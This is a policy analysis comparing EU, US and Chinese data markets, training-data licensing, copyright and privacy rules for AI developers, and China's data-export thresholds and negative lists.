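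## Market records from the EU and the US: data spaces, brokers and licensing deals

The weak record of China's exchanges counts against the policy only if other ways of getting data to developers work better. European governments write rules for data sharing and subsidize shared infrastructure, while American companies mostly trade data on their own terms. European records mainly cover registered firms and public spending, and American records mainly cover prices and company revenue, so the two are hard to compare with each other or with China's.

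### Three EU laws and a strategy

The first of the EU's laws, the Data Governance Act, has applied since September 2023. Its purpose, according to data.europa.eu's *The Data Governance Act after one year*, was to unlock data that can't be shared openly, such as sensitive public records. It also created a legal category of data intermediaries, firms that connect people who hold data with people who want it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the rules for these firms in its public register. An intermediary can charge for its service but can't sell the data or build its own product from it. It must run the service through a separate legal entity and can't offer better prices to customers who buy its other services.

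The second law, the Data Act, covers connected products such as cars, tractors and factory machines. Since September 12, 2025, companies that hold data from these products have had to share it with the products' users and with third parties in the EU. For example, a wind farm could have the turbine maker send its sensor readings to an independent company that trains fault-detection models. The duty extends to trade secrets, with safeguards for confidentiality. The act therefore applies to the industrial records that the USCC staff consider scarce. China tries to give the owners of such records a reason to sell them, whereas the EU requires manufacturers to share them. A developer that wants turbine data in the EU still has to reach an agreement with each wind farm.

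The third law sets up the European Health Data Space. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to use most kinds of health records for purposes other than treating the patient. Genomic and other data will follow by March 2031. Hospitals will have to make the records available, and users will work with them in secure environments. In the made-up case of the two hospitals and the cancer-detection developer, this system would replace the bargaining altogether.

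In November 2025 the European Commission added a plan aimed directly at AI, the *Data Union Strategy*. Its main new institutions are data labs, which help companies pool, clean, label and anonymize data. Suppose a firm wants to predict faults in electric cars, but no carmaker will hand over its sensor data. A lab would let the firm train its model on the readings while they stay on each carmaker's own systems. This can reduce a carmaker's fear of leaks, but participation is voluntary, so a carmaker that does not want a rival to benefit can still refuse.

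The strategy also lists 477 billion tokens of text already available for European languages and calls this comparable to leading AI training datasets. The largest training sets of 2024 had ten trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many. The collection could still be valuable for small languages, for which developers have very little text.

### Fewer intermediaries than planned

The European Commission expected the Data Governance Act to produce a market of 100 to 150 intermediaries. Only 27 had registered by November 2025, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which explains the case for changing the law. The online register, which grows as countries report new firms, lists 33. France has 12 and the Netherlands ten, while Germany, Italy and Poland have none. The register doesn't record sales, so it can't show how much data any firm has moved.

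National governments caused some of the delay. In May 2024 the Commission opened legal proceedings against 18 countries that had not named an authority to supervise intermediaries, and six still had not named one in November 2025. The neutrality rules caused more lasting trouble. Intermediaries told evaluators they struggled to sustain a business when they could not enrich the data or analyze it across sectors. In a meeting of the EU's expert board on data, half of respondents called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome.

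The European experience partly supports Liu Wei and colleagues in the Chinese dispute over whether exchanges should also act as dealers. They want to delay strict separation of the two roles. From the start, Europe imposed neutrality rules of the kind that Hou and Shi want, and few firms entered. The support is only partial because late supervision and low awareness of the service also held the market back.

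The Commission now wants to make registration voluntary and drop the requirement for a separate entity. Its staff estimate that this would cut an intermediary's fixed costs by about 17 percent and bring in 21 to 36 more firms. They calculated the number of firms by applying growth of 13 to 22 percent to the 150 once expected. The same growth applied to the 27 that had registered would add only four to six. The staff also concede that a voluntary scheme could make the market less transparent and reduce users' trust, although they think the effect would be small while the market is small.

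The change is part of a larger bill, the Digital Omnibus, which would also merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act. EU governments agreed on their position on the bill on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they then had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

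### Data spaces and open data in use

Between 2021 and 2024 the European Commission put €336 million into 14 data spaces, an average of €24 million each, and it planned about €100 million more from 2026. This is a modest public investment, and there is no EU-wide figure for the transactions it has produced. The Commission describes the task ahead as moving from pilot projects and fragmented initiatives to a connected system. Five years after the EU announced its data strategy, the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore similarly judged that regulation had advanced well but that working infrastructure and data flows had come more slowly than expected.

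Catena-X, the car industry's data space, has run commercially since late 2023, and suppliers use it to share records about individual parts, such as their carbon footprint. The Commission considers the manufacturing and finance data spaces mature enough to move toward private funding, and will concentrate public money on fields such as health, energy and transport. The European Cancer Image Data Space is due to hold more than 60 million anonymized images by 2027, which would make it a substantial resource for medical AI if the images are varied and well labeled.

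The Data Act is too new to judge. The European Commission reported in November 2025 that it had no evidence yet of the law's effects, and a full evaluation is due in 2028. Some companies already worried about losing secrets to foreign rivals, and 42 percent of respondents to a public consultation were concerned that unclear foreign law makes confidential data hard to protect.

Europe has better evidence on free public data, which larger companies are more likely to use. Five percent of companies with 10 to 49 employees analyze government open data, compared with 11 percent of medium-sized companies and 22 percent of large ones, although they all have the same access. Large companies have the staff to clean the data and connect it to their own systems. The Commission has proposed letting public bodies charge very large companies more. In a public consultation, 42 percent of respondents favored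 a special regime for the biggest platforms and 33 percent opposed it.

### Four ways to measure Europe's data market

The EU has paid for estimates of its data economy since 2013, and the totals depend heavily on the definition. The newest figures appear in Castilla-La Mancha's *Anexo C. Análisis del Informe sobre el Mercado Europeo de Datos 2024-2026* (2026), a Spanish regional government's summary of the latest study:

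| Measure | What it counts | 2024 (billion euros) | 2025 forecast (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data economy | Effects of data on the whole economy | 580 | 631 |
| Data companies' revenue | Data products and services sold by suppliers in the EU, including exports | 103.2 | 115.2 |
| Data market | Data products and services bought in the EU, including imports | 90 | 100.0 |
| Data monetization | Revenue from selling data | 29.5 | None given |

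The largest figure for 2024 is about 20 times the smallest, and journalists sometimes confuse the figures. Euronews (2026), for example, gave the size of the EU's data market in 2025 as more than €115 billion, but that is the forecast for companies' revenue.

The EU's data monetization figure is the closest match to China's figure for data trade, which was 160 billion yuan in 2024, or about €21 billion at that year's exchange rates. By these estimates, EU companies sold about 40 percent more data by value than Chinese companies, in an economy of similar size and without a state exchange. The comparison is rough because the European figure comes from a consultancy's model and the Chinese figure from officials' estimates, and neither separates out sales to AI developers. But it doesn't support the idea that a country needs state exchanges to have a large data trade.

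### American data brokers

The oldest part of the US data market consists of data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they usually have no dealings with. They sell public records, purchase histories and phone locations, mainly to advertisers, lenders and firms that check identities. No federal law requires all data brokers to register or report their sales.

Estimates of data brokers' total revenue are weak. Commercial research firms often put it above $200 billion a year worldwide, but they define a broker differently and rarely publish their methods. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine brokers to answer questions, and *Data Brokers* (2014) reported that their combined revenue in 2012 was $426 million, nearly half of it from marketing. The nine were only a sample and the figure is old, but it comes from the companies'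 own accounts. Adding up the revenue of large credit bureaus would give a much bigger total, but that revenue also includes software, fraud checks and scores sold without the data behind them.

Several states have filled part of the gap. Vermont passed the first broker registry law in 2018, and California, Texas and Oregon followed. California's register lists roughly 500 companies. Since August 2026, brokers there have also had to act on deletion requests, which residents file once on a state website for all registered brokers. This will shrink the supply of personal data over time, whereas China's policy aims to expand the supply of data.

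Since 2026, California has also required brokers to disclose whether they sold personal data to a developer of generative AI, or shared it with one, in the past year. This disclosure is more useful for judging the AI market than anything in the published Chinese survey, but brokers only have to answer yes or no, without giving an amount.

### What AI developers pay for text

Developers also license text directly from publishers and websites. The parties rarely publish the terms, so most known prices come from press reports and company filings. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google's agreement with the discussion site Reddit was worth about $60 million a year. In its 2024 prospectus, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts totaling $203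 million, with terms of two to three years. The Journal reported that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

Together, the News Corp, Google–Reddit and Times deals come to about $130 million a year, roughly 3 percent of the $4.4 billion that passed through or was registered on Chinese exchanges in 2024. These are among the largest licensing deals that reporters have uncovered, but many others are secret, so the real total is higher.

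Licensing is too expensive to supply a whole training set, as book prices show. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so the company would pay 4 cents a token. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would cost $400 billion. A used copy of the same book might cost $5, a thousandth as much, which helps explain why AI companies have bought used books in bulk. Whether they can legally train on those copies depends on the country.

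Buyers of licensed data usually get legal safety, fresh material and convenient delivery, but rarely exclusive use. Reddit, for example, signed with Google in early 2024 and with OpenAI a few months later. Nationality has not been much of a barrier either, since OpenAI has licensed news from the German publisher Axel Springer and the French newspaper Le Monde. A developer that falls behind because it lacks licensed text can usually buy a similar license, so these deals are unlikely to give any country a durable edge.

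### Data made to order

AI developers also pay people to create new data. Workers label images, rank a model's answers, or write difficult problems with worked solutions. As models improved, developers began hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers instead of general crowd workers. Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg, and Reuters reported that its competitor Surge AI took in more than $1 billion. By October 2025, Mercor, which recruits experts, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at an average of about $85 an hour, which implies over 17,000 hours of work a day.

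In 2024, the combined revenue of Scale and Surge alone equaled about two-fifths of China's on-exchange data trade. The figures are only roughly comparable, since the two companies also sell software and testing services, and some of their customers are not AI developers. But their revenue is more closely tied to AI than most Chinese data trade is.

Commissioned data avoids most of the obstacles that economists have described. The developer writes the specification, so it knows what it is buying, and it can check the first batch before ordering the rest. Nobody else owns the records, and the contract can stop the supplier from selling them again. China's private labeling platforms work similarly. A private market can therefore supply large amounts of training data without a state venue, but only data that people can produce on request, which excludes records such as ten years of maintenance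 logs from a steel mill.

Suppliers still need to be seen as neutral. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale, and Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with the company soon afterwards. Their orders could have shown Meta, a competitor, what their next models were being trained to do. American suppliers do plenty of business without the rules against this conflict that apply to European intermediaries, which have little business. Scale's customers protected themselves by leaving, which was easy because there were other suppliers.

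### What the federal government supplies

The federal government's main contribution is free data. Anyone in the world can use its open data site, so foreign developers gain as much as American ones. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House set out to build the world's largest and best collection of AI-ready scientific datasets. It asked officials to recommend minimum quality standards for biological, chemical and other scientific data, and to require federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets that their AI models use. It also proposed secure computing environments where approved users could work with restricted federal data, and told agencies to explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal land.

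Most of these are instructions to agencies, and the plan sets no targets for the amount of data. Without such targets, officials are less tempted to focus on volume, but progress is harder to measure.

The Genesis Mission is more concrete. President Trump launched it with an executive order on November 24, 2025, directing the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for training AI models and running experiments. The department's 17 laboratories hold decades of results in fields such as fusion, materials and nuclear physics. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in February 2026 it published 26 scientific challenges. The order gave the department 120 days to choose an initial set of data and models, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the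 platform working on at least one challenge. It doesn't specify how much data outside developers should receive.

Genesis looks more like China's use of public data than like the rest of the American market, because the government decides who can use records it already owns. But it doesn't sell the data or need private companies to list theirs. If some of the results exist nowhere else and stay restricted, rivals couldn't buy them, which could give American developers an advantage in a few sciences. Rivals could still run their own experiments, but some would take years.

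### The three markets compared

Only one study has measured all three economies by a single method. Glennon, Kolding and colleagues (2023), in *Second Report on Facts and Figures*, an earlier round of the EU's data market study, estimated the markets for data products and services in 2022, before the year had ended. The table sets their figures beside the latest counts of data sales:

| Economy | Who organizes the market | Latest count of data sales | Data market in 2022 (Glennon and colleagues) | How comparable |
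|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | State exchanges and licensed operators, though most trade is private | 160 billion yuan (about €21 billion) in 2024, an official estimate | €39.7 billion | Sales roughly comparable with the EU's; the 2022 figure is doubtful |
| EU | Private companies, under EU sharing rules and with subsidized data spaces | €29.5 billion in 2024, a consultancy's estimate | €73.0 billion | Sales roughly comparable with China's |
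| United States | Private companies, with registers of brokers in some states | No comparable figure exists | €289.5 billion | Only the 2022 figure can be compared, and it covers much more than data sales |

By this measure, the American market was about four times the size of Europe's and seven times the size of China's. But the study also counts research, business information and IT services connected with data. Glennon and colleagues attribute America's strength to tools and software, and name the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The American lead is therefore mostly in selling the means to store and analyze data, and it does not show that American companies sell one another more data than European or Chinese companies do.

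The Chinese figure is also inconsistent with the size of China's economy. Glennon and colleagues put the €39.7 billion at 0.9 percent of China's GDP, which implies a GDP of about €4.4 trillion. The actual GDP was around €17 trillion, so either the amount or the percentage is wrong. If the percentage is right, China's data market was about €150 billion, twice the EU's. China's market could therefore be larger or smaller than the EU's, but the United States would still rank first.

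Participant counts don't allow a useful comparison either. By the end of 2025, China had connected at least 4,000 exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants, with more than 13,000 products on offer, according to figures USCC staff collected. The EU's register has 33 intermediaries and California's has roughly 500 brokers. The three lists cover different kinds of business, and a long list can include many firms that sell very little.

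None of the three governments publishes how much AI developers spend on data, the figure that matters most for the claim of an AI lead. The nearest substitute is the revenue of companies such as Scale and Surge. That revenue suggests that American developers were already spending heavily on training data in 2024, in private deals and mostly on data made to order.

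## Legal texts on training data: what each jurisdiction lets developers use

Developers pay for data partly because the law stops them from taking it. Privacy law limits what they can do with records about people, copyright law limits the copying of books, articles and images, and China also bars certain content from training data. If these rules bound Western developers much more tightly than Chinese ones, China could have an advantage in training data even if its exchanges never sold any. Chinese developers do face legal limits, despite frequent claims that they face none, but the legal texts don't show how strictly those limits are enforced.

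### Consent and lawful sources in China

China's main rules on training data are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Under Article 7, developers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. A draft from April 2023 would have required them to guarantee these qualities, which would have been very hard for developers training on web text.

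The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover a fault-detection model that a steel company uses in its own mills, or a chatbot offered only abroad. The USCC staff's argument depends on industrial data, and many models trained on such data would not have to meet these rules, though privacy and copyright law would still apply.

*China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) describes the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 as the baseline for later AI rules. EU law lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the harm to the people concerned, a ground called "legitimate interest". The Chinese law has no such ground, so a developer generally needs consent. The main exception is Article 27, which lets companies make reasonable use of information that people have already made public, unless those people object. A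 developer could therefore train on someone's public restaurant review without consent, but not on their private chats. Medical, financial and location data require separate consent.

China's Copyright Law does not list model training among the uses that need no license, but judges have been lenient toward it. The best-known cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a website whose image generator had reproduced the character to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because another company had trained the model. Courts in Hangzhou later ordered a platform where users had adapted a model with Ultraman pictures to pay 30,000 yuan, but reasoned that judges should be more tolerant of training than of what a model produces. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow these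 rulings.

### How content screening reshapes the Chinese corpus

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee turned the duties on training data into numbers, in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the standard describes what assessors look for. Under the 2024 text, the checks on training data run as follows:

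1. The developer samples each source before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful, the developer may not use the source.
2. The developer repeats the test on the material it has collected.
3. People check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent must pass.
4. Software checks at least a tenth of the corpus, and at least 98 percent must pass.

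The banned material includes pornography, incitement to violence, and calls for subversion or separatism. Because the 5 percent test applies to whole sources, it can remove far more text than it targets. If 60,000 of a discussion forum's million posts are banned material, the developer loses the whole forum, including 940,000 harmless posts about cooking, football and car repairs. If only 40,000 are banned material, the developer can filter them out and keep the other 960,000. The test therefore most affects sites where people argue about politics, and it gives developers a reason to prefer state media and licensed publishers.

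Platforms also delete a lot of text before developers can sample it. Since 2016 the Cyberspace Administration has run yearly campaigns to "clean" the Chinese internet. According to Jernite and colleagues, the campaigns have targeted pornography and harassment, but also "historical nihilism", or questioning official accounts of history. A site that has obeyed these campaigns will probably pass the 5 percent test, but its remaining text is already one-sided.

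Neither effect is likely to make a model much weaker in general. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, losing 5 percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus would raise the loss by about 0.0007. Losing half would raise it by about 0.011, which equals half a year of OpenAI's progress at its pre-2026 pace. The damage would be greater in some subjects. A model trained on little open argument about Chinese politics or recent history will learn less about them, but its average loss would barely change. Chinese text is also scarce, so each lost source matters more.

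TC260-003 also tells developers not to gather pages whose owners have refused collection, for example in a robots.txt file. On this point, the Chinese text is stricter than American law.

### Europe's opt-out and public summary

Since 2019, EU copyright law has let anyone copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them by computer, a practice called text and data mining. Owners can opt out, but for works published online they must do so in a machine-readable form. A robots.txt file, which is only a request in the United States, can therefore have legal force in Europe. Research organizations may ignore the opt-out.

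German courts have begun to define the limits of this exception. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, a nonprofit that had copied a photographer's picture while building a free image dataset. A photo agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated copying, but the court was not convinced that software could read such terms in 2021. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. In its view, the exception covers copying for analysis but not a model that has memorized the text, so a developer can copy a work lawfully and still infringe copyright if the model memorizes it.

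The EU's AI Act adds a duty to disclose. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and a list of the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by volume. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The duty applies to any general-purpose model offered in the EU, even if it is free or was trained elsewhere, so DeepSeek must publish the same kind of summary as OpenAI. The summary can help a newspaper learn that a developer scraped its site, but not which articles the developer took. The nearest American counterpart is a California law that has required developers to post a summary of their datasets since January 2026.

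The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already allows developers to train on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, if they need the data and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users, and Meta went ahead within days. Developers are held back more by uncertainty than by prohibition. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that whether training is allowed still depends in each case on which data is used, for what purpose, and at what risk to the people in it.

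### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The European Commission tried to reduce that uncertainty in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus bill would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR, naming legitimate interest as a basis for developing and running AI. It would also have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names, would no longer have counted as personal for a company that could not identify the people in it.

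National governments first opposed the AI clause, Article 88c, and then accepted it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of April 15, 2026 explicitly opposed the article. The May 21 text still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but the position that governments adopted on October 21 brought it back as Article 88bis. Governments also kept the existing definition of personal data, which the EU's data protection supervisor had defended. White reported his warning that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

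According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the governments' text would let a developer train on personal data without consent, subject to safeguards and people's right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could be present only incidentally. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

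A new Article 25a on pseudonymized data could do more for data markets. Suppose a bank replaces its customers' names with codes and sells their payment histories to a developer. If the developer couldn't identify the customers, the records would not count as personal data in its hands. They would count again if the developer passed them to a company that could identify the customers. The bank would still have to comply with the GDPR, but the buyer would face much less legal risk.

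The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it served AI, including data about people who had never been a company's customers. Cornelißen reads the article as still requiring a developer to weigh its interest against those people's interests. The wording supports Cornelißen's reading, because the article refers to the existing GDPR ground, which includes that test. But noyb's concern has some basis in practice, because courts may find it hard to rule against an interest that lawmakers have singled out by name, and people can't object to training they don't know about.

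noyb also expects the change to help American platforms most, since few European companies have comparable amounts of data or money. This is plausible, because the rule would apply to everyone, and a company with twenty years of users' posts would gain more from it than a start-up.

Cornelißen reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Germany objected mainly over trade secrets, so it may have opposed the package while accepting its AI clause. The position is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Only the part of the package that amends the AI Act, mostly by postponing deadlines, is in force.

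### American privacy law and fair use

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only statutes that protect particular kinds of records, such as medical files, bank data and information about young children. About twenty states have broader laws, but these mostly exempt publicly available information. Even under the federal medical rules, a hospital that has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates, can sell its scans for training without asking patients. A Chinese hospital would have to get each patient's separate consent or irreversibly anonymize the scans. In Europe, Article 88bis would not cover the scans, because it applies to data collected incidentally and hospitals collect scans deliberately.

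Copyright is the greater risk for American developers. Whether they can train on protected works without permission depends on fair use. Judges decide whether copying is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the developer copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025, for different reasons. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirate sites was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he considered the training highly transformative, so the authors needed strong proof of harm to their sales, and they offered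 none. Other authors with better evidence could win.

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material that included headnotes, short summaries of court opinions written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross wanted to serve the same customers, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for protecting the headnotes at all. Ross had argued that they were too close to the public court opinions they summarized.

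The decision may not apply to chatbots. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool did not generate text and that it competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. But the court's reasoning puts specialist developers at more risk than general ones. A company that trains a medical reference tool on a publisher's medical reference work would be in much the same position as Ross, and specialist sources are the ones most likely to improve a model.

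The next large test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in an October 29 brief that unlicensed training harms a licensing market that already exists. Stein has to follow a 1994 appeals ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles without paying for available licenses. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm. If Stein does count them, the licenses that developers have bought from News Corp, Reddit and others will strengthen the case against unlicensed training. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by the technology trade group CCIA, defends training as fair use.

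### The price of pirated books

ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 to Anthropic's settlement over its pirated library. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, which is less than the $5,000 per title in the HarperCollins deal but about 600 times the $5 price of a used copy. Anthropic could have bought used copies of all the books for around $2.4 million, and Alsup had ruled that buying print books and scanning them was fair use. The settlement therefore penalizes how Anthropic obtained the books and leaves a cheap, lawful way open.

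Some music companies have become suppliers to AI developers through settlements. In late 2025, Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno. Both deals included licenses for future products.

### Who is least constrained, by kind of data

Domestic developers face these main limits:

| Kind of data | China | EU | United States | Fewest limits |
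|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Content screening, respect for refusals, no clear copyright exception | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Fair use, with more risk for competing products | United States |
| Personal data | Consent, or reasonable use of what people made public | Legitimate interest, judged case by case | Few limits outside health, finance and children's data | United States |
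| Public records | Fees for commercial use | Mostly reusable, often free | Federal works have no copyright | United States |
| Industrial data | The owner's agreement, with extra duties for "important data" | The owner's agreement, or the machine user's request | The owner's agreement | EU, in some cases |

Chinese public records are available on less generous terms than American ones. Since early 2025, according to Jernite and colleagues, central rules have directed public bodies to assess a fair fee for commercial use, while use for the public benefit stays free. Local governments choose what to release and set fees below a national ceiling. American federal reports are free to developers in both countries. China's approach may be broader in one respect, because a licensed operator can sell products based on records too sensitive to publish.

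Privacy and copyright law matter least for industrial data. Readings from a turbine are usually not creative works and seldom describe a person, so in all three jurisdictions the main barrier is that whoever holds the data may refuse to share it. The EU's Data Act weakens that barrier by letting a turbine's user pass its data to a developer. The developer may not use the data to build a competing turbine, and the user may not send it to the largest platforms, which include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and ByteDance.

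### Do Chinese developers face no legal limits?

China imposes more duties on the choice of training data for a public chatbot than the United States does, so the claim is false as a description of the law. China also checks compliance before launch, whereas American courts mostly intervene years later.

The claim is more accurate for copyright enforcement. The Ultraman awards of 10,000 and 30,000 yuan (about $1,400 and $4,200) are too small to change a large company's behavior. The $3,000 per book that Anthropic will pay falls between them, but American class actions let hundreds of thousands of owners recover money in a single case, and Chinese copyright owners have no equally effective way to sue together. Screening is also hard for outsiders to verify, because the developer chooses its sources and does much of the sampling.

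The Chinese rules have not kept companies from building large models. Jernite and colleagues counted 15 Chinese and 4 American organizations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count leaves out developers that keep their large models private, as the leading American companies do, so it does not measure who is ahead. But it suggests that Chinese developers can find enough lawful or tolerated data to train at that scale.

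## Legal texts on data export: localization and transfer rules compared

Besides regulating the training data that developers use at home, governments regulate which data can reach developers abroad. Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) counts 35 countries with localization or transfer rules in 2017 and 62 countries and regions in 2023. The rules in China, the EU and the United States differ. Chinese regulators screen exports by the kind and amount of data. EU law sets conditions on sending even one person's record abroad. US law does not restrict most exports but blocks certain sales to a short list of countries.

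### China's storage duty and export thresholds

China's Cybersecurity Law places its strictest duty on operators of critical information infrastructure, systems such as power grids and payment networks whose failure would seriously harm the country. These operators must store personal information and important data inside China, and they usually need a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The privacy law extends the storage duty to companies that hold personal information on very large numbers of people. Other companies can send copies abroad after following the required procedure. Remote access counts as export, so an engineer in Boston who opens a file on a Shanghai server triggers the same rules as one who receives a copy.

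Exporting important data requires a security assessment, whatever the quantity. For years companies could not tell which data counted as important. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), a company does not have to declare its data as important unless a ministry or local government has notified it or publicly designated the data as such. Data from trade, academic cooperation or cross-border manufacturing can be exported freely if it contains no personal information or important data. A factory can therefore send its vibration readings abroad without any procedure unless officials have designated them as important.

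Data that requires an assessment can still be exported. The Cyberspace Administration reported that by March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which concerned important data. It rejected seven of those 44. The 44 applications listed 509 data items, and the agency approved 325 of them, or 64 percent, for export.

For personal information, the procedure depends on how many people the data covers. Companies that do not run critical infrastructure count everyone whose data they have sent abroad since January 1 of the current year:

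| Procedure | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 100,000 people | Not available |
| Standard contract or certification | 100,000 to under 1 million | Under 10,000 |
| Security assessment | 1 million or more | 10,000 or more |

The Beijing Lawyers Association's *律师办理数据出境法律业务操作指引（2024）* lists health, biometric, financial and location data as sensitive, along with any data about children under 14. When counting the data they export, companies can leave out data on their own staff and data they must send to carry out a customer's contract, such as a hotel booking. Foreign data that a company brings to China for processing can leave again without an export procedure, as long as no Chinese personal information or important data has been added.

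These thresholds are much looser than the original ones. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), a company needed an assessment once it had sent ordinary data on 100,000 people abroad since January 1 of the previous year. The procedure has changed less, though since 2024 an approval has lasted three years instead of two. The company assesses the risks itself and files through the regulator's provincial office. The national regulator then has 45 working days from accepting the file, or longer in complicated cases. A company using a standard contract instead signs the government's model terms with the foreign recipient and files them afterwards. In either case, the company must normally inform people and get their separate consent if consent is its legal ground.

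Breaking the privacy law can cost a company 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million) or 5 percent of its previous year's revenue. Illegally exporting important data can cost up to 10 million yuan. In September 2025 Chinese police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai subsidiary, which had sent customers' details to France without using any of the three procedures.

### Negative lists and the changes of 2026

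The 2024 provisions also let free-trade zones write negative lists, which name the data that still needs an export procedure. Data in a listed sector that is not on the list can be exported without one. When Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* was published, ten provincial-level zones had issued lists.

In 2026 Shanghai and Beijing, the two largest cities, extended their negative lists from the free-trade zones to the whole city. Shanghai's new rules, issued on April 24, cover reinsurance, shipping, retail and hospitality, and meteorology. Beijing's, issued on May 11, cover nine sectors and 612 data fields, according to Beijing Daily's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). The nine sectors include AI training data, drugs, medical devices and self-driving cars.

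Shanghai Municipal Government's *Q&A* (2026) explains that companies can send data abroad without a procedure if the data is not on the negative list. This applies only to the listed sectors. According to a note at the front of Shanghai's list, all other sectors follow the national rules, and operators of critical infrastructure are excluded. Shanghai can, however, apply lists from other places, including lists for pharmaceuticals.

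The lists often raise the headcounts as well. In Beijing, an airline handling customer service needs an assessment only once it has exported ordinary data on 5 million people, against 1 million nationally. For AI, Beijing's list sets these limits on sensitive personal information in training data:

| Training data | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Images or audio | 10,000 to under 50,000 people | 50,000 or more |
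| Text | 10,000 to under 100,000 | 100,000 or more |

The limits apply only to AI companies that are training models, developing algorithms or testing products. The list does not cover video, so the national thresholds apply to it. It also classes "high-value" data related to an industry's competitiveness as important data, such as algorithm source code and foundation-model data. The chapter on self-driving cars uses similar wording for algorithms and training images that affect China's international competitiveness. This is the clearest evidence in any of the Chinese texts that export control is partly meant to protect an AI lead.

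Under Beijing's filing guide, district officials have ten working days to check an application to use a list before city agencies jointly review it. Beijing's management measures do not extend the exemption to recipients on China's blacklist for personal data. Xinhua reported in August that the Beijing branch of South Korea's NongHyup Bank had become the first bank to use a list, soon after the first AI case and filings by the drug makers Sanofi and MSD.

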